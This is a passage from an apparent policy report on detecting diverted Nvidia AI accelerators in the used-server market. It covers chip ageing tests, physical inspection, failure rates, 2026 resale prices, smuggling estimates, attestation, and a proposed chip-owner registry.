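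The most promising idea for existing hardware comes from research on much simpler chips. *Ageing Monitoring for Commercial Microcontrollers Based on Timing Windows* (2026) describes a way to find the highest frequency at which an off-the-shelf microcontroller still works correctly. That limit falls as the chip wears, even if its normal speed stays the same. Someone could try the same on a GPU by raising its clock at a fixed voltage and temperature until it made errors, if Nvidia's software allowed it.

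Accelerators may already contain useful oscillators. Alnuayri and colleagues note that manufacturers build ring oscillators into modern chips to check the production process. To use them, an outsider would need Nvidia to provide access to the oscillators' current readings and the readings taken at the factory.

A data-centre operator could run the missing experiment fairly easily. The operator would take a few hundred H100s with complete logs of hours, temperature and voltage, add some unused ones from the same production period, and have testers estimate each chip's hours without seeing the logs. This would show whether the errors were closer to 14% or to a factor of 36.

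### Inspecting the package and solder

Physical inspection is currently the only accepted way to detect recycled chips, according to Dimopoulos. Inspectors check the package and pins under a microscope for wear, old solder and rubbed-out markings, and can also examine the inside for defects. No clear standard defines a counterfeit, so the verdict depends on an expert's judgement.

Chowdhury and colleagues list several industry standards for this work, including AS6171 and IDEA-STD-1010. The recommended tests include X-rays, analysis of the package material, and acoustic microscopy, which uses sound to find hidden gaps and cracks. Others pull on the wires inside the package or check how firmly the silicon is attached. Electrical tests check whether the chip works normally. Chowdhury and colleagues say high costs, long test times and low confidence in the results have limited the use of these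 methods.

Kim and colleagues point out that some physical tests take hours and destroy the part, so inspectors apply them to a small sample. That is reasonable for a reel of cheap chips, but the owner of a $550,000 B300 server is unlikely to agree to destructive testing.

Many chip packages carry a date code for the year and week of production, the only physical mark that directly shows when a chip was made. If a supposed H100 had a code from 2019, three years before the model's launch, an inspector would know something was wrong. But counterfeiters sand packages down and print new markings, so a plausible date proves little unless the surface is original. On an accelerator, the inspector may also have to remove the heat sink to see the code.

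Solder is better evidence of repair than of age, because it shows whether someone has moved a chip from one board to another. Recyclers often remove chips with intense heat, which can leave residue on the contacts and hidden damage inside. A GPU that has run for four years on its original board would have none of these signs, while a lightly used one that a repair shop had moved to a new board might have all of them.

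Automated image analysis can look for sanded or reprinted surfaces, but Chowdhury and colleagues note that machine-learning versions must be trained on pictures of genuine new chips and retrained as counterfeiters improve. Those pictures should be easier to get for accelerators than for the obsolete parts that most of this research concerns. A whole server also offers clues that are easier to check, such as dust in the heat sinks and scratches on the connectors, though a careful refurbisher will have cleaned the heat sinks and may have replaced the connectors.

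## Service life and resale prices of A100 and H100 servers

Even a reliable silicon test of remaining service life would help the officer separate honest sellers from smugglers only if the two groups sold servers at different stages of life, with data centres selling worn-out machines and smugglers selling fresh ones. The prosecuted smuggling cases fit this pattern, but most honest sales don't. Few A100s and H100s have worn out so far, and some of the oldest ones rose in price in 2026.

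### How often GPUs fail

Some of the best records for these two models come from Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. In that time the operators replaced four A100s that would no longer start and two H100s with memory errors that the chip could not repair. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, converts these counts into yearly rates:

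A100: 4 / (448 × 895/365) ≈ 0.36% a year

H100: 2 / (608 × 146/365) ≈ 0.82% a year

At a constant 0.36% a year per GPU, an eight-GPU server would have about a 13% chance of losing at least one GPU in five years. The gap between the two models may be due to chance, because only two H100s were replaced and their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. Delta's GPUs were also fairly lightly used, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. Its H100s were a version that Nvidia combines with its own central processor, not the kind in eight-GPU servers.

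People often cite a much higher failure rate of 9% a year for H100s, but this figure counts interruptions to training, and a GPU can interrupt a job without failing permanently. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Zeoli notes that 148 of these involved faulty GPUs and 72 involved GPU memory, which together come to about nine interruptions a year for every hundred GPUs.

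*Leto* (2026) distinguishes failures after which a job can resume on the same hardware from failures that first need a reset, repair or replacement. At ByteDance, restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, it resolved 73%. These results are too far apart to provide a standard fraction for converting interruptions into dead chips, and the second category also includes GPUs that needed only a reset.

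Other counts have the same limitation. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused the largest share of interruptions, at 22.9%. The share caused by faulty GPU computation had fallen to 7.4%, partly because the operators aggressively isolated malfunctioning GPUs. A buyer might ask such an operator whether the isolated GPUs are in the lot. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. That is far above Delta's replacement rate, probably because it includes failures in other parts of the system.

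Logged memory repairs are good evidence that an A100 or H100 has been used, but a poor measure of how much. When part of the chip's memory fails, the chip can switch to one of up to 512 spare rows, and the system logs the change. These failures are rare. At Delta, Cui and colleagues found only one uncorrectable memory error per 283,271 hours of A100 operation, or about 32 years. If errors occurred at random, roughly 86% of A100s would have none after five years of continuous running, so a clean record is weak evidence that a chip is unused.

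### Whether failures rise with age

No published study appears to have followed A100s or H100s from new to old. The four replacements at Delta are too few to show a trend. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) has a far larger sample, with 24,000 of Meta's A100s and more than 150 million GPU hours, but covers only 11 months. Researchers have to turn to older GPUs in government supercomputers for longer histories.

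The Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had 27,756 V100s, the data-centre model before the A100. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) examined its records from January 2020 to May 2022 and found 295 double-bit errors, in which two bits flip in the same piece of memory and the hardware can detect the damage but not correct it. The errors occurred on 112 GPUs, or 0.4% of the total, and the monthly count stayed about level. Zeoli presents that 0.4% as the result of five and a half years of running, but the records cover less than two and a half.

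Summit GPUs with heavier long-term workloads were more likely to develop memory errors later. High temperatures made little difference. Errors also recurred on the same GPUs. 33 had more than one error, often within hours or days, and the operators decommissioned 11 of those. A chip's workload and individual characteristics therefore seem to predict its future reliability better than its production date does.

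*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation on Titan, Summit's predecessor, which ran from 2012 to 2019. It found that reliability depended strongly on how well the machine removed heat. Summit's records show no such link for memory errors, but the Titan study also covers other failures, and the two machines were cooled differently.

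According to Goedecke's reading of the Titan survival curves in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, more than 95% of the GPUs in the cage nearest the cold air were still working after three years. After six years, the figure was above 90% in the cage's best positions and just over 60% in its worst, so two GPUs of the same age in the same cage could have very different chances of survival.

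Titan had a wave of failures when many of its GPUs were three or four years old, mostly because of a faulty type of resistor on the circuit board rather than general ageing. The wave ended in early 2017. The replacements failed in a different pattern from the originals, so *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) treats pooling the two batches as misleading. Pooling could also mislead buyers of a pallet of servers from several owners, because one average failure rate could hide the difference between a good batch and a bad one.

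Failures may well rise with age eventually, since transistors wear. But over the first five or six years, cooling, workload and manufacturing batch seem to matter at least as much as age. Someone selling a working five-year-old A100 server probably has a reason other than imminent failure.

### When a working chip stops paying

Google has said that it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server. Goedecke cites both statements against the popular claim that AI GPUs last three years at most under heavy use, which he traces to an anonymous Google architect quoted by an anonymous investor on social media in 2024. Executives have an interest in reporting long service lives, but these statements come from named companies describing their own equipment.

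Cloud providers also retired earlier models only after about seven to nine years. According to Zeoli, Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the model's launch. Microsoft retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies dropped the K80 after about seven. Chip failure was not the reason for any of these retirements. Software can also end a chip's useful life. In August 2025, Nvidia released a version of CUDA, its programming software for GPUs, that no longer supported the V100's generation.

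An owner gains from keeping an old GPU as long as its rent exceeds the cash cost of running it, because the purchase money has already gone. For the A100, Zeoli puts the rent at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and the cash cost at about $0.40, mostly for space in a data centre. If a customer rents the GPU for 6,132 hours a year, or 70% of the time, and the owner pays that cost only for those hours, the surplus is

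(1.02 − 0.40) × 6,132 ≈ $3,800 a year at the low rent

(1.58 − 0.40) × 6,132 ≈ $7,200 a year at the high rent

A company might sell A100s that still make money because it is short of electricity. Goedecke cites a comparison in which a newer GPU draws twice the power of an A100 but does five times the work. A company that can't get more power would therefore do better to replace its A100s with newer chips. Another company with spare power could buy the A100s and run them profitably. They would still be in good working order, with years of service left.

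Rental prices also change too much for anyone to predict economic life well. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, according to Zeoli. The price on one-year contracts fell to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a surge in demand for AI models and coding tools. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, and that Meta would probably keep using GPUs after writing off their full cost. An engineer who had certified an H100's remaining economic life in October 2025 would have needed to lengthen the estimate six months later, even though the chip was older.

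### Depreciation periods

Companies also choose a useful life for servers in their accounts, and most large buyers spread the cost evenly over this period. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares the latest annual reports, which give useful lives for servers as a whole, not for GPUs.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some servers and network equipment | Cut some from six to five in January 2025 |
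| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Raised most to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated |
| CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs | Six years | Raised from five in January 2023 |

On the same day in 2025, Amazon shortened the period over which it depreciates servers, and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon cited the faster pace of technology, especially in AI, and its change reduced that year's profit by $1.0 billion. Meta's change added $2.59 billion to its profit. Both companies were buying much the same kind of hardware, so the periods partly reflect each company's judgement about how it will use that hardware.

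The investor Michael Burry thinks the depreciation periods are too long and estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that software can keep old hardware productive. Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that old chips still working does not prove the accounting right, because a chip can run perfectly and still earn too little. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* explains that several of the companies do not list depreciation separately on their income statements, which makes the accounting hard for outsiders to check.

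These depreciation periods are of limited help to an officer trying to work out why a server is for sale. An A100 server that went into service in January 2021 reached a book value of zero in January 2026 if depreciated over five years, and will reach it in January 2027 if depreciated over six. A sale around then would be unsurprising, but an owner can also sell much earlier without taking a loss. Zeoli's example is an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server, network and storage. After three and a half years, its book value would be about $16,700 on a six-year schedule or $12,000 on a five-year one, and used H100s sold for roughly that much or more in 2026.

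### Who sells retired accelerators, and who buys them

Companies with surplus GPUs often sell through a broker or an IT asset disposition firm, which collects retired equipment, erases its data and resells or recycles it. The dealer exIT Technologies, for example, offers used 80 GB A100s in multiples of eight, either alone or already in servers (*Buy Used A100 80G For less*). It is therefore normal for this trade to sell pallets of eight-GPU servers with no link to their first owner.

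Buyers of used GPUs are often companies that want to run AI models and do not need the fastest hardware. Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets* reports that a GPU typically trains leading models for its first two years, handles users' requests in real time in its third and fourth, and does less urgent work in its fifth and sixth. These ages are approximate, and a GPU can go through all three stages inside one company without being sold. Meta's plan to keep using its old GPUs suggests that many will.

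This affects how plausible a seller's story is. If the Amazon executive's remark was accurate, nobody could honestly have offered an A100 server as retired Amazon stock in February 2026. Asking the named data centre whether it had sold any servers of that model would be a better check for an officer than estimating their wear. Conversely, the owners who put almost new B300s up for sale after the November 2026 rule on remote access had a lawful reason to sell them.

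### Prices in 2026

Prices for used A100s and H100s vary widely. Hashrate Index (2026) describes the A100 as the easiest used GPU to buy or sell, and found refurbished 40-gigabyte versions from about $7,800 in early 2026. Other A100s were listed for up to about $18,900. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, puts used H100s at $15,000 to $28,000, compared with as much as $50,000 during the mid-2024 shortage. These are mostly asking prices, and Hashrate Index warns that private deals can be much cheaper. A hobbyist forum post cited by IntuitionLabs puts 40-gigabyte A100s at only $2,000 to $4,000 on auction sites.

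Prices in China moved much more sharply. The Financial Times, citing chip traders, reported in July 2026 that the price of an A100 server there had risen from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which relays the report, attributes the rise to American, Taiwanese and Malaysian investigations that had closed smuggling routes, and to Chinese customs blocking the H200s that Washington had agreed to allow into China. The price of a system with eight B300s had doubled in six months to more than 8 million yuan.

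A100 servers in China clearly still had a market in 2026, when the model was about six years old and many of the servers were about five. Age limits and several of the Basel proposals are based partly on the assumption that equipment this old has no real market. A rule that presumed these servers to be waste would have misclassified goods whose price had just tripled. The traders had a motive to quote high prices, and 600,000 yuan was the top of the range, but even a much smaller rise would be hard to explain if the servers were worthless.

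Tom's Hardware expects prices to keep rising until Huawei makes more of its competing chips or Beijing allows imports of the H200. If either happened, an A100 server could lose much of its value within months, and neither the rise nor the fall would be due to its physical condition.

The increase also changes the incentive to smuggle old chips. At about seven yuan to the dollar, 200,000 yuan is roughly $29,000 and 600,000 is roughly $86,000. Eight refurbished A100s at the lowest American listing price come to

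8 × $7,800 = $62,400

before the cost of the server around them. At the late-2025 price, a smuggler who paid the American asking price would have lost money on each server. At the top price in July 2026 there was room for a profit, if the server held eight GPUs and the other costs were modest. The A100 is still above the US control threshold, so an old server can be both attractive to a lawful buyer in Texas and worth diverting to Shenzhen.

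### Estimates of total smuggling

The officer's level of suspicion should also depend on how much smuggling there is. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s to China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

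Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One started with diversion cases listed from indictments and news reports, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The median result was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI uses a central value of about 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its 90% range is 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. If the known cases delivered 150,000 H100-equivalents, total smuggling would be about 190,000 at a share of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%.

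A single case can also make a large difference. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 as a possible diversion, though its model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

For its resale-based estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, with most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added chips that buyers might have imported without a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

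Much of the evidence for this market comes from reporters who contacted sellers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, many of whom had dozens of chips a month. In August the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. One seller told the newspaper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. In 2025 the Financial Times reported sales of more than $1 billion in about three months, about $400 million of it by one company. Dealers talk to journalists partly because selling these chips is not illegal inside China.

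The two methods roughly agree, but they are not fully independent because some transactions appear in both sets of evidence. The seller counts are mostly from 2024, so the 2025 estimate is based on less evidence. Epoch AI's result is still more informative than a count of proven cases. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, searched public records and identified 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, but says these findings almost certainly understate the trade.

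Nvidia's figure for diversion is far lower. After a security firm found B300s in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, an Nvidia spokesperson told reporters that diversion was "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* includes this quote and the spokesperson's mention of tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries.

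Nvidia and Epoch AI may both be right, because they are measuring different things. The cases in Epoch AI's list that look like enforcement actions involve about 100,000 chips, which would be 0.5% of the total if Nvidia had 20 million GPUs in mind. Epoch AI's estimate also includes undetected smuggling, and it counts computing power, which gives more weight to the fast chips that smugglers prefer. Nvidia's percentage is a poor measure of total diversion because undetected smuggling never appears in court cases.

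Neither figure measures the share of diverted servers on the used market, because smugglers sell many new servers that never mix with retired stock, and honest owners keep most of their servers. An officer at a port that handles a lot of transit trade to China might see far more diverted servers than a dealer in Ohio.

### Sorting 1,000 servers by age

All the figures in this example are invented. Sellers offer 1,000 used servers, of which 50 are diverted. An inspector flags every server under two years old. That catches 90% of the diverted servers, because smugglers prefer recent models, but also 30% of the honest ones:

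diverted and flagged: 0.90 × 50 = 45

honest and flagged: 0.30 × 950 = 285

The test catches nine in ten diverted servers, but only 45 of the 330 servers it flags, or about 14%, are diverted. It is better at clearing servers, since only 5 of the 670 it doesn't flag, or 0.7%, are diverted.

The result depends on the mix of servers as much as on the test. The table changes one assumption at a time.

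| Invented case, per 1,000 servers | Diverted servers | Diverted and flagged | Honest and flagged | Diverted share of flagged servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| Fewer diverted servers | 10 | 9 | 297 | 3% |
| More honest sales of young servers (60% flagged) | 50 | 45 | 570 | 7% |
| Smugglers deal in all ages (30% flagged) | 50 | 15 | 285 | 5% |
| Smugglers prefer old servers (20% flagged) | 50 | 10 | 285 | 3% |

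If only 10 in 1,000 servers were diverted, the inspector would have to open 306 machines to find nine of them. A sudden sale of young servers, like the one that followed the November 2026 rule, halves the chance that a flagged server was diverted, even if smugglers' behavior stays the same.

If smugglers deal in servers of all ages, 5% of the flagged servers are diverted, the same share as among all 1,000, so inspecting flagged servers is no better than picking servers at random. In the last case, 40 of the 705 unflagged servers are diverted, or nearly 6%, so a flagged server is slightly less likely than average to be diverted.

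A short formula covers all five cases. Odds here are the number of diverted servers divided by the number of honest ones:

odds among flagged servers = odds among all servers × (share of diverted flagged / share of honest flagged)

In the original example, the odds that a flagged server was diverted are 50/950 × 0.90/0.30 = 3/19, so 3 in every 22 flagged servers were diverted. For at least half of the flagged servers to be diverted, the ratio 0.90/0.30 would have to rise to 19 or more. A test that caught 90% of diverted servers could then flag no more than about 4.7% of servers that were not diverted. A test based on age is unlikely to be that accurate while data centres and cloud companies also sell recent hardware.

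The original example is closest to the prosecuted cases, in which nearly all the goods were new. It also roughly fits Epoch AI's estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, and that by 2025 about half were from the newer generation that includes the B200 and B300. But these figures mostly predate the jump in A100 prices. Nvidia stopped making the A100 in 2024, according to Goedecke, so by the end of 2026 almost every A100 will be more than two years old. If higher prices have drawn smugglers to A100 servers, an "under two years old" test would miss nearly all of those servers.

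## Identity stored inside the chip and proposals for a chip registry

A chip's electronic identity can connect a server to a particular owner if the identity is genuine and somebody has kept records under it. The server's age and price can only make the seller's story more or less plausible.

### What a working accelerator reports

Nvidia's management software prints a long list of details about every GPU in a running server. According to Nvidia's manual, these include:

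- the model, with part numbers for the GPU and its board;
- the board's serial number;
- a unique identifier for the GPU, called a UUID, which appears on no label;
- a 64-bit device number, also unique to the GPU;
- the versions of its firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs the chip;
- on some systems, the serial number of the chassis and the slot that the GPU occupies.

The officer can quickly check for moved stickers by comparing the chassis number with the label on the outside. If the server has a management controller, she may be able to read the GPU serial numbers there too, although some controllers cannot list them, according to Nvidia's guide.

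The board serial number alone is a poor basis for a registry. According to the manual, several GPUs on one board may share a serial number, and in the guide's sample replies a baseboard has the same serial number as one of its GPUs. The UUID and the device number identify the individual GPU.

The software also keeps lifetime counts of memory errors. On the A100 and later models, its reset command no longer clears these counts, so a count above zero would cast doubt on a seller's claim that a GPU is unused.

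The officer sees all of these details as ordinary text. If she reads them on the seller's machine, she relies on the seller's software to display them accurately.

### Attestation

Attestation lets an inspector check a chip's identity without trusting the computer around it. It uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key makes signatures, which anyone with the matching public key can check. Nvidia burns a unique private key into each recent data-centre GPU during manufacture. It also issues a certificate, a signed file confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device.

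*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study that includes experiments on H100s, describes the procedure:

1. The inspector's checking program, called the verifier, collects five certificates. Two come from the GPU and three from its driver. They form a chain of signatures that ends in a root certificate, which Nvidia signs itself.

2. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It then checks the signatures and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

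3. The verifier sends the GPU a challenge, a random number that it uses only once.

4. The GPU returns a signed report containing that number and 64 records of its firmware and settings. It signs with a separate attestation key, which one of the five certificates links to the key from the factory.

5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number. A report saved from an earlier test would contain the wrong number and fail.

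6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for that firmware and compares them with the records in the report.

If every step succeeds, the response came from a genuine Nvidia chip that holds that key, and the chip's firmware is unaltered. The inspector must still confirm that this is the chip in front of her, so she should run the test on equipment she controls.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the 31 results that the current version can return for each GPU, including the model, a unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, and the state of the certificates. None of them concerns the owner, the address or the sale, so a B300 diverted to Shenzhen would pass in the same way as one sold lawfully in Texas.

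Attestation also covers only the chip, not the card around it. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a buyer of second-hand H100 cards asked whether they were counterfeit or refurbished. The cards were the plug-in type, but they reported the device code of the version made for eight-GPU servers and had warranty stickers that the buyer had not seen on other H100s. The reply explained that attestation could confirm, "to a degree of certainty", that the chip was a real H100, but that it would still succeed if someone had removed a chip from a server module and got it working on a plug-in card. Such a transplant could affect reliability and warranty for the buyer, and it means that an officer may be inspecting a genuine chip on a board with a different history.

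The test is also inconvenient to run at a port. According to the forum reply, an H100 has to be in confidential-computing mode, which protects data from the computer's owner, and the server needs a suitable Intel or AMD processor. The verifier also needs Nvidia's online services or recent copies of their data. The A100 is harder to test because Nvidia introduced full confidential computing with the H100, although its list of results allows for chips of the A100's generation. An officer can therefore probably read an A100's serial number but may not be able to prove that it is genuine.

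Shavit (2023) writes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that hardware-security specialists generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to a chip to be able to undermine its cryptographic attestation. Most such attacks leave damage that would be very hard to hide from a later physical inspection, so he also recommends tamper-evident packaging and in-person visits.

### Reliance on Nvidia

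Nvidia creates the keys, signs the certificates, decides which to revoke and publishes the reference values. Another company's verifier may still rely on Nvidia. Intel's attestation service, for example, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service and copies the results into its own signed reply.

Outsiders cannot fully check the design either, and have to infer much of it. For example, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* found that Nvidia's patents and one of its presentations name different parts of the chip as the source of the signed report. The difference does not change the test a user runs.

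This dependence on Nvidia is acceptable for a buyer who only wants to avoid a fake, since Nvidia has a strong incentive to expose counterfeits. It is a bigger problem for export enforcement, because Nvidia sells the chips and says that diversion is insignificant, and it would be worse still for two governments that distrust each other. Shavit suggests that chip designers use open-source security hardware, which each government could inspect for hidden access. He notes that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft have agreed to adopt one such design, called Caliptra.

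### Physical unclonable functions

A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives a chip's identity from small manufacturing differences that the factory cannot control, so nobody has to write a key into the chip. The start-up pattern of SRAM is a common example. The factory records the pattern, and an inspector later compares a new reading with it. Even the manufacturer could not deliberately make a second chip with the same pattern.

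The comparison has to tolerate errors because some cells settle differently from one start-up to the next. If a registry stores 256 cells per chip, and each cell has a 10% chance of changing when the same chip restarts and a 50% chance of differing between two chips, the average number of differences is about 26 for the right chip and 128 for a wrong one. If the inspector accepts up to 64 differences and the cells behave independently, she will reject the right chip less than once in ten billion tests and accept any given wrong chip less than once in a hundred trillion.

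Turning the pattern into a cryptographic key is harder because a single wrong bit spoils the key. With the same 10% error rate, the chance of reading all 256 bits correctly is

0.9²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.000000000002

Designers therefore use many cells for each bit and correct the errors. If 15 cells decided each bit by majority vote, the key would fail in just under 1% of start-ups. If wear raised the cells' error rate to 20%, the key would fail in about two-thirds of start-ups. Real products use stronger error correction, so these are not the failure rates of any actual chip, but they show why a designer has to allow for ageing before relying on a PUF to identify old hardware.

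Physical unclonable functions (PUFs) are little help in identifying A100s and H100s already on the market unless someone took a reading from each chip when it was new. The key that Nvidia burns into the H100 doesn't require an earlier reading, but anyone relying on it has to trust the factory that put it there.

### Records that already exist

A genuine identity reveals an owner only when somebody looks it up. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg tried such a lookup on a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs in a Shanghai data centre. A Chinese company had offered the rack as collateral for a 96 million yuan (about $14 million) loan, and the loan documents included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and learned the model and the manufacturer, Gigabyte of Taiwan.

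Reporters then asked Gigabyte who had bought the rack and when. It declined to answer, citing company policy, and said that it complied with the law. How the rack reached Shanghai remains unclear. The serial number had led in minutes to Gigabyte, which probably knew the first buyer, but journalists could not force it to disclose the name. An investigator with legal powers might have obtained the name, although the rack may have been resold several times after the first sale.

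Nvidia offers a more detailed, opt-in service called Fleet Intelligence free of charge. A program on each server reports which GPUs it contains and their condition. The service can also run daily attestation checks, but only on the B300's generation and the newer Vera Rubin. Nvidia says the software cannot change how a GPU operates. An honest operator could use these reports to show a buyer that a set of B300s had been running in its fleet until last week. A smuggler would not install the program, but because participation is optional, a GPU's absence from the service is not evidence of smuggling.

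The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, argues that well-designed security mechanisms in AI hardware could help detect and deter smuggling. It points out that Google already verifies remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. However, Google is checking chips it knows it owns, whereas a customs authority would have to check chips belonging to thousands of companies, some of which would not want to cooperate.

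### Shavit's chip-owner directory

Shavit proposes a directory of the owners of all specialised AI chips. He wants it mainly to verify rules on training large AI models, since a government cannot check how companies use their chips without knowing which chips they have. The directory could also help trace diverted chips.

The registry would start tracking chips at the factory. Shavit counts fewer than two dozen plants worldwide able to make chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023, few enough for governments to monitor. Each company that handles the silicon would be accountable for it, including any that went missing, until the next company took over. When a finished chip reached its final owner, the registry would link the chip's unique number to that owner. An international consortium of governments might run the system, and small purchases by individuals could be exempt.

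After that, the owner would have to keep the entry up to date when reselling a chip or when one was damaged. Shavit does not work out the paperwork for these events. One arrangement might look like this:

| Event | Who reports | Change to the entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip maker | Adds the chip's key, device number and board serial number | Compare with factory output |
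| First sale | Seller and buyer | Adds the owner and site | Compare the two reports |
| Resale | Seller and buyer | Replaces the owner and site | Compare the two reports |
| Move to another site | Owner | Replaces the site | Visit the new site |
| Repair | Workshop | Links the chip to its new board | Run attestation after the repair |
| Scrapping | Owner and recycler | Closes the entry | Count the chips at the recycler |

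If the seller and the buyer both had to report each resale, neither could make a false entry alone, but they could still do so together. If they didn't report a sale, the directory would still list the old owner, who would remain responsible for producing the chip when an inspector asked for it.

Repairs would be the most likely source of errors in a registry, even if everyone reported honestly. If a workshop moves a GPU to another board, its key stays the same but the board serial number changes. A registry that stored only serial numbers would then show a missing board in one place and an unknown one in another. Workshops also replace single GPUs in eight-GPU servers, so the registry needs an entry for each chip as well as for the server.

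Someone needs to physically verify that a chip has been scrapped, because a chip listed as destroyed will never be inspected again. Shavit proposes that authorities investigate any owner who reports many chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition. Nvidia could also revoke a scrapped chip's certificate, so the chip would fail attestation if it reappeared. The chip could still do ordinary work, which does not depend on the certificate.

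### Inspections and their cost

Under Shavit's plan, inspectors would pick registry entries at random and ask the owner to produce those chips, either at the data centre or at a neutral site. They would first confirm each serial number, which shows that the owner has not secretly resold the chip. For his wider purpose, they would also read a log of what the chip had been computing and look for tampering.

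His estimate of the workload assumes ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. He wants a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. A month-long run of that size would need about 1,270 of the chips, and each would have a 95% chance of having logged some evidence. The chance that one randomly chosen chip exposes the run is therefore

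1,270 / 10,000,000 × 0.95 ≈ 0.00012

and the number of chips to inspect each month is

ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00012) ≈ 19,000

That comes to about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the job would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Shavit does not estimate the cost. If each inspector cost $250,000 a year, an invented figure, the total would be $58 million, or $5.80 per chip. The database, the transport of servers and the lost computing time would be extra.

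Checking whether an owner still has its chips is much easier, because diversion on a large scale leaves a large gap. If Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, really is missing 50,000 of its 136,000 GPUs, the chance that ten randomly chosen ones would all be present is

(86,000 / 136,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

so ten requests would have a 99% chance of exposing the gap. If an owner had sold only 1% of its chips, an inspector would need 230 requests for a 90% chance of finding one missing. Small diversions by many owners would therefore be much more expensive to find than one big one. The inspectors would also have to read each chip's electronic identity, since checking stickers would leave them open to the trick that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro-related case.

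### Privacy

A complete registry would show who owns most of the world's AI computing power and where they keep it. Companies may not want competitors to have that information, and governments may not want to share it with other governments. To limit what inspectors see, Shavit proposes that they check training records without viewing the underlying data or models, and that owners be able to send servers to a neutral site instead of admitting them to a data centre. A registry meant only to trace sales could omit the training records.

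Foreign customers may still suspect that a registry is a step towards surveillance. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware (Thubron, *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*). A registry needs none of these functions, because its entries change only when people report something, but that may not reassure a buyer who has to report to a foreign government. American proposals for location checks on chips also make it harder to distinguish a registry from tracking.

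### Sixty-four unlabelled boards

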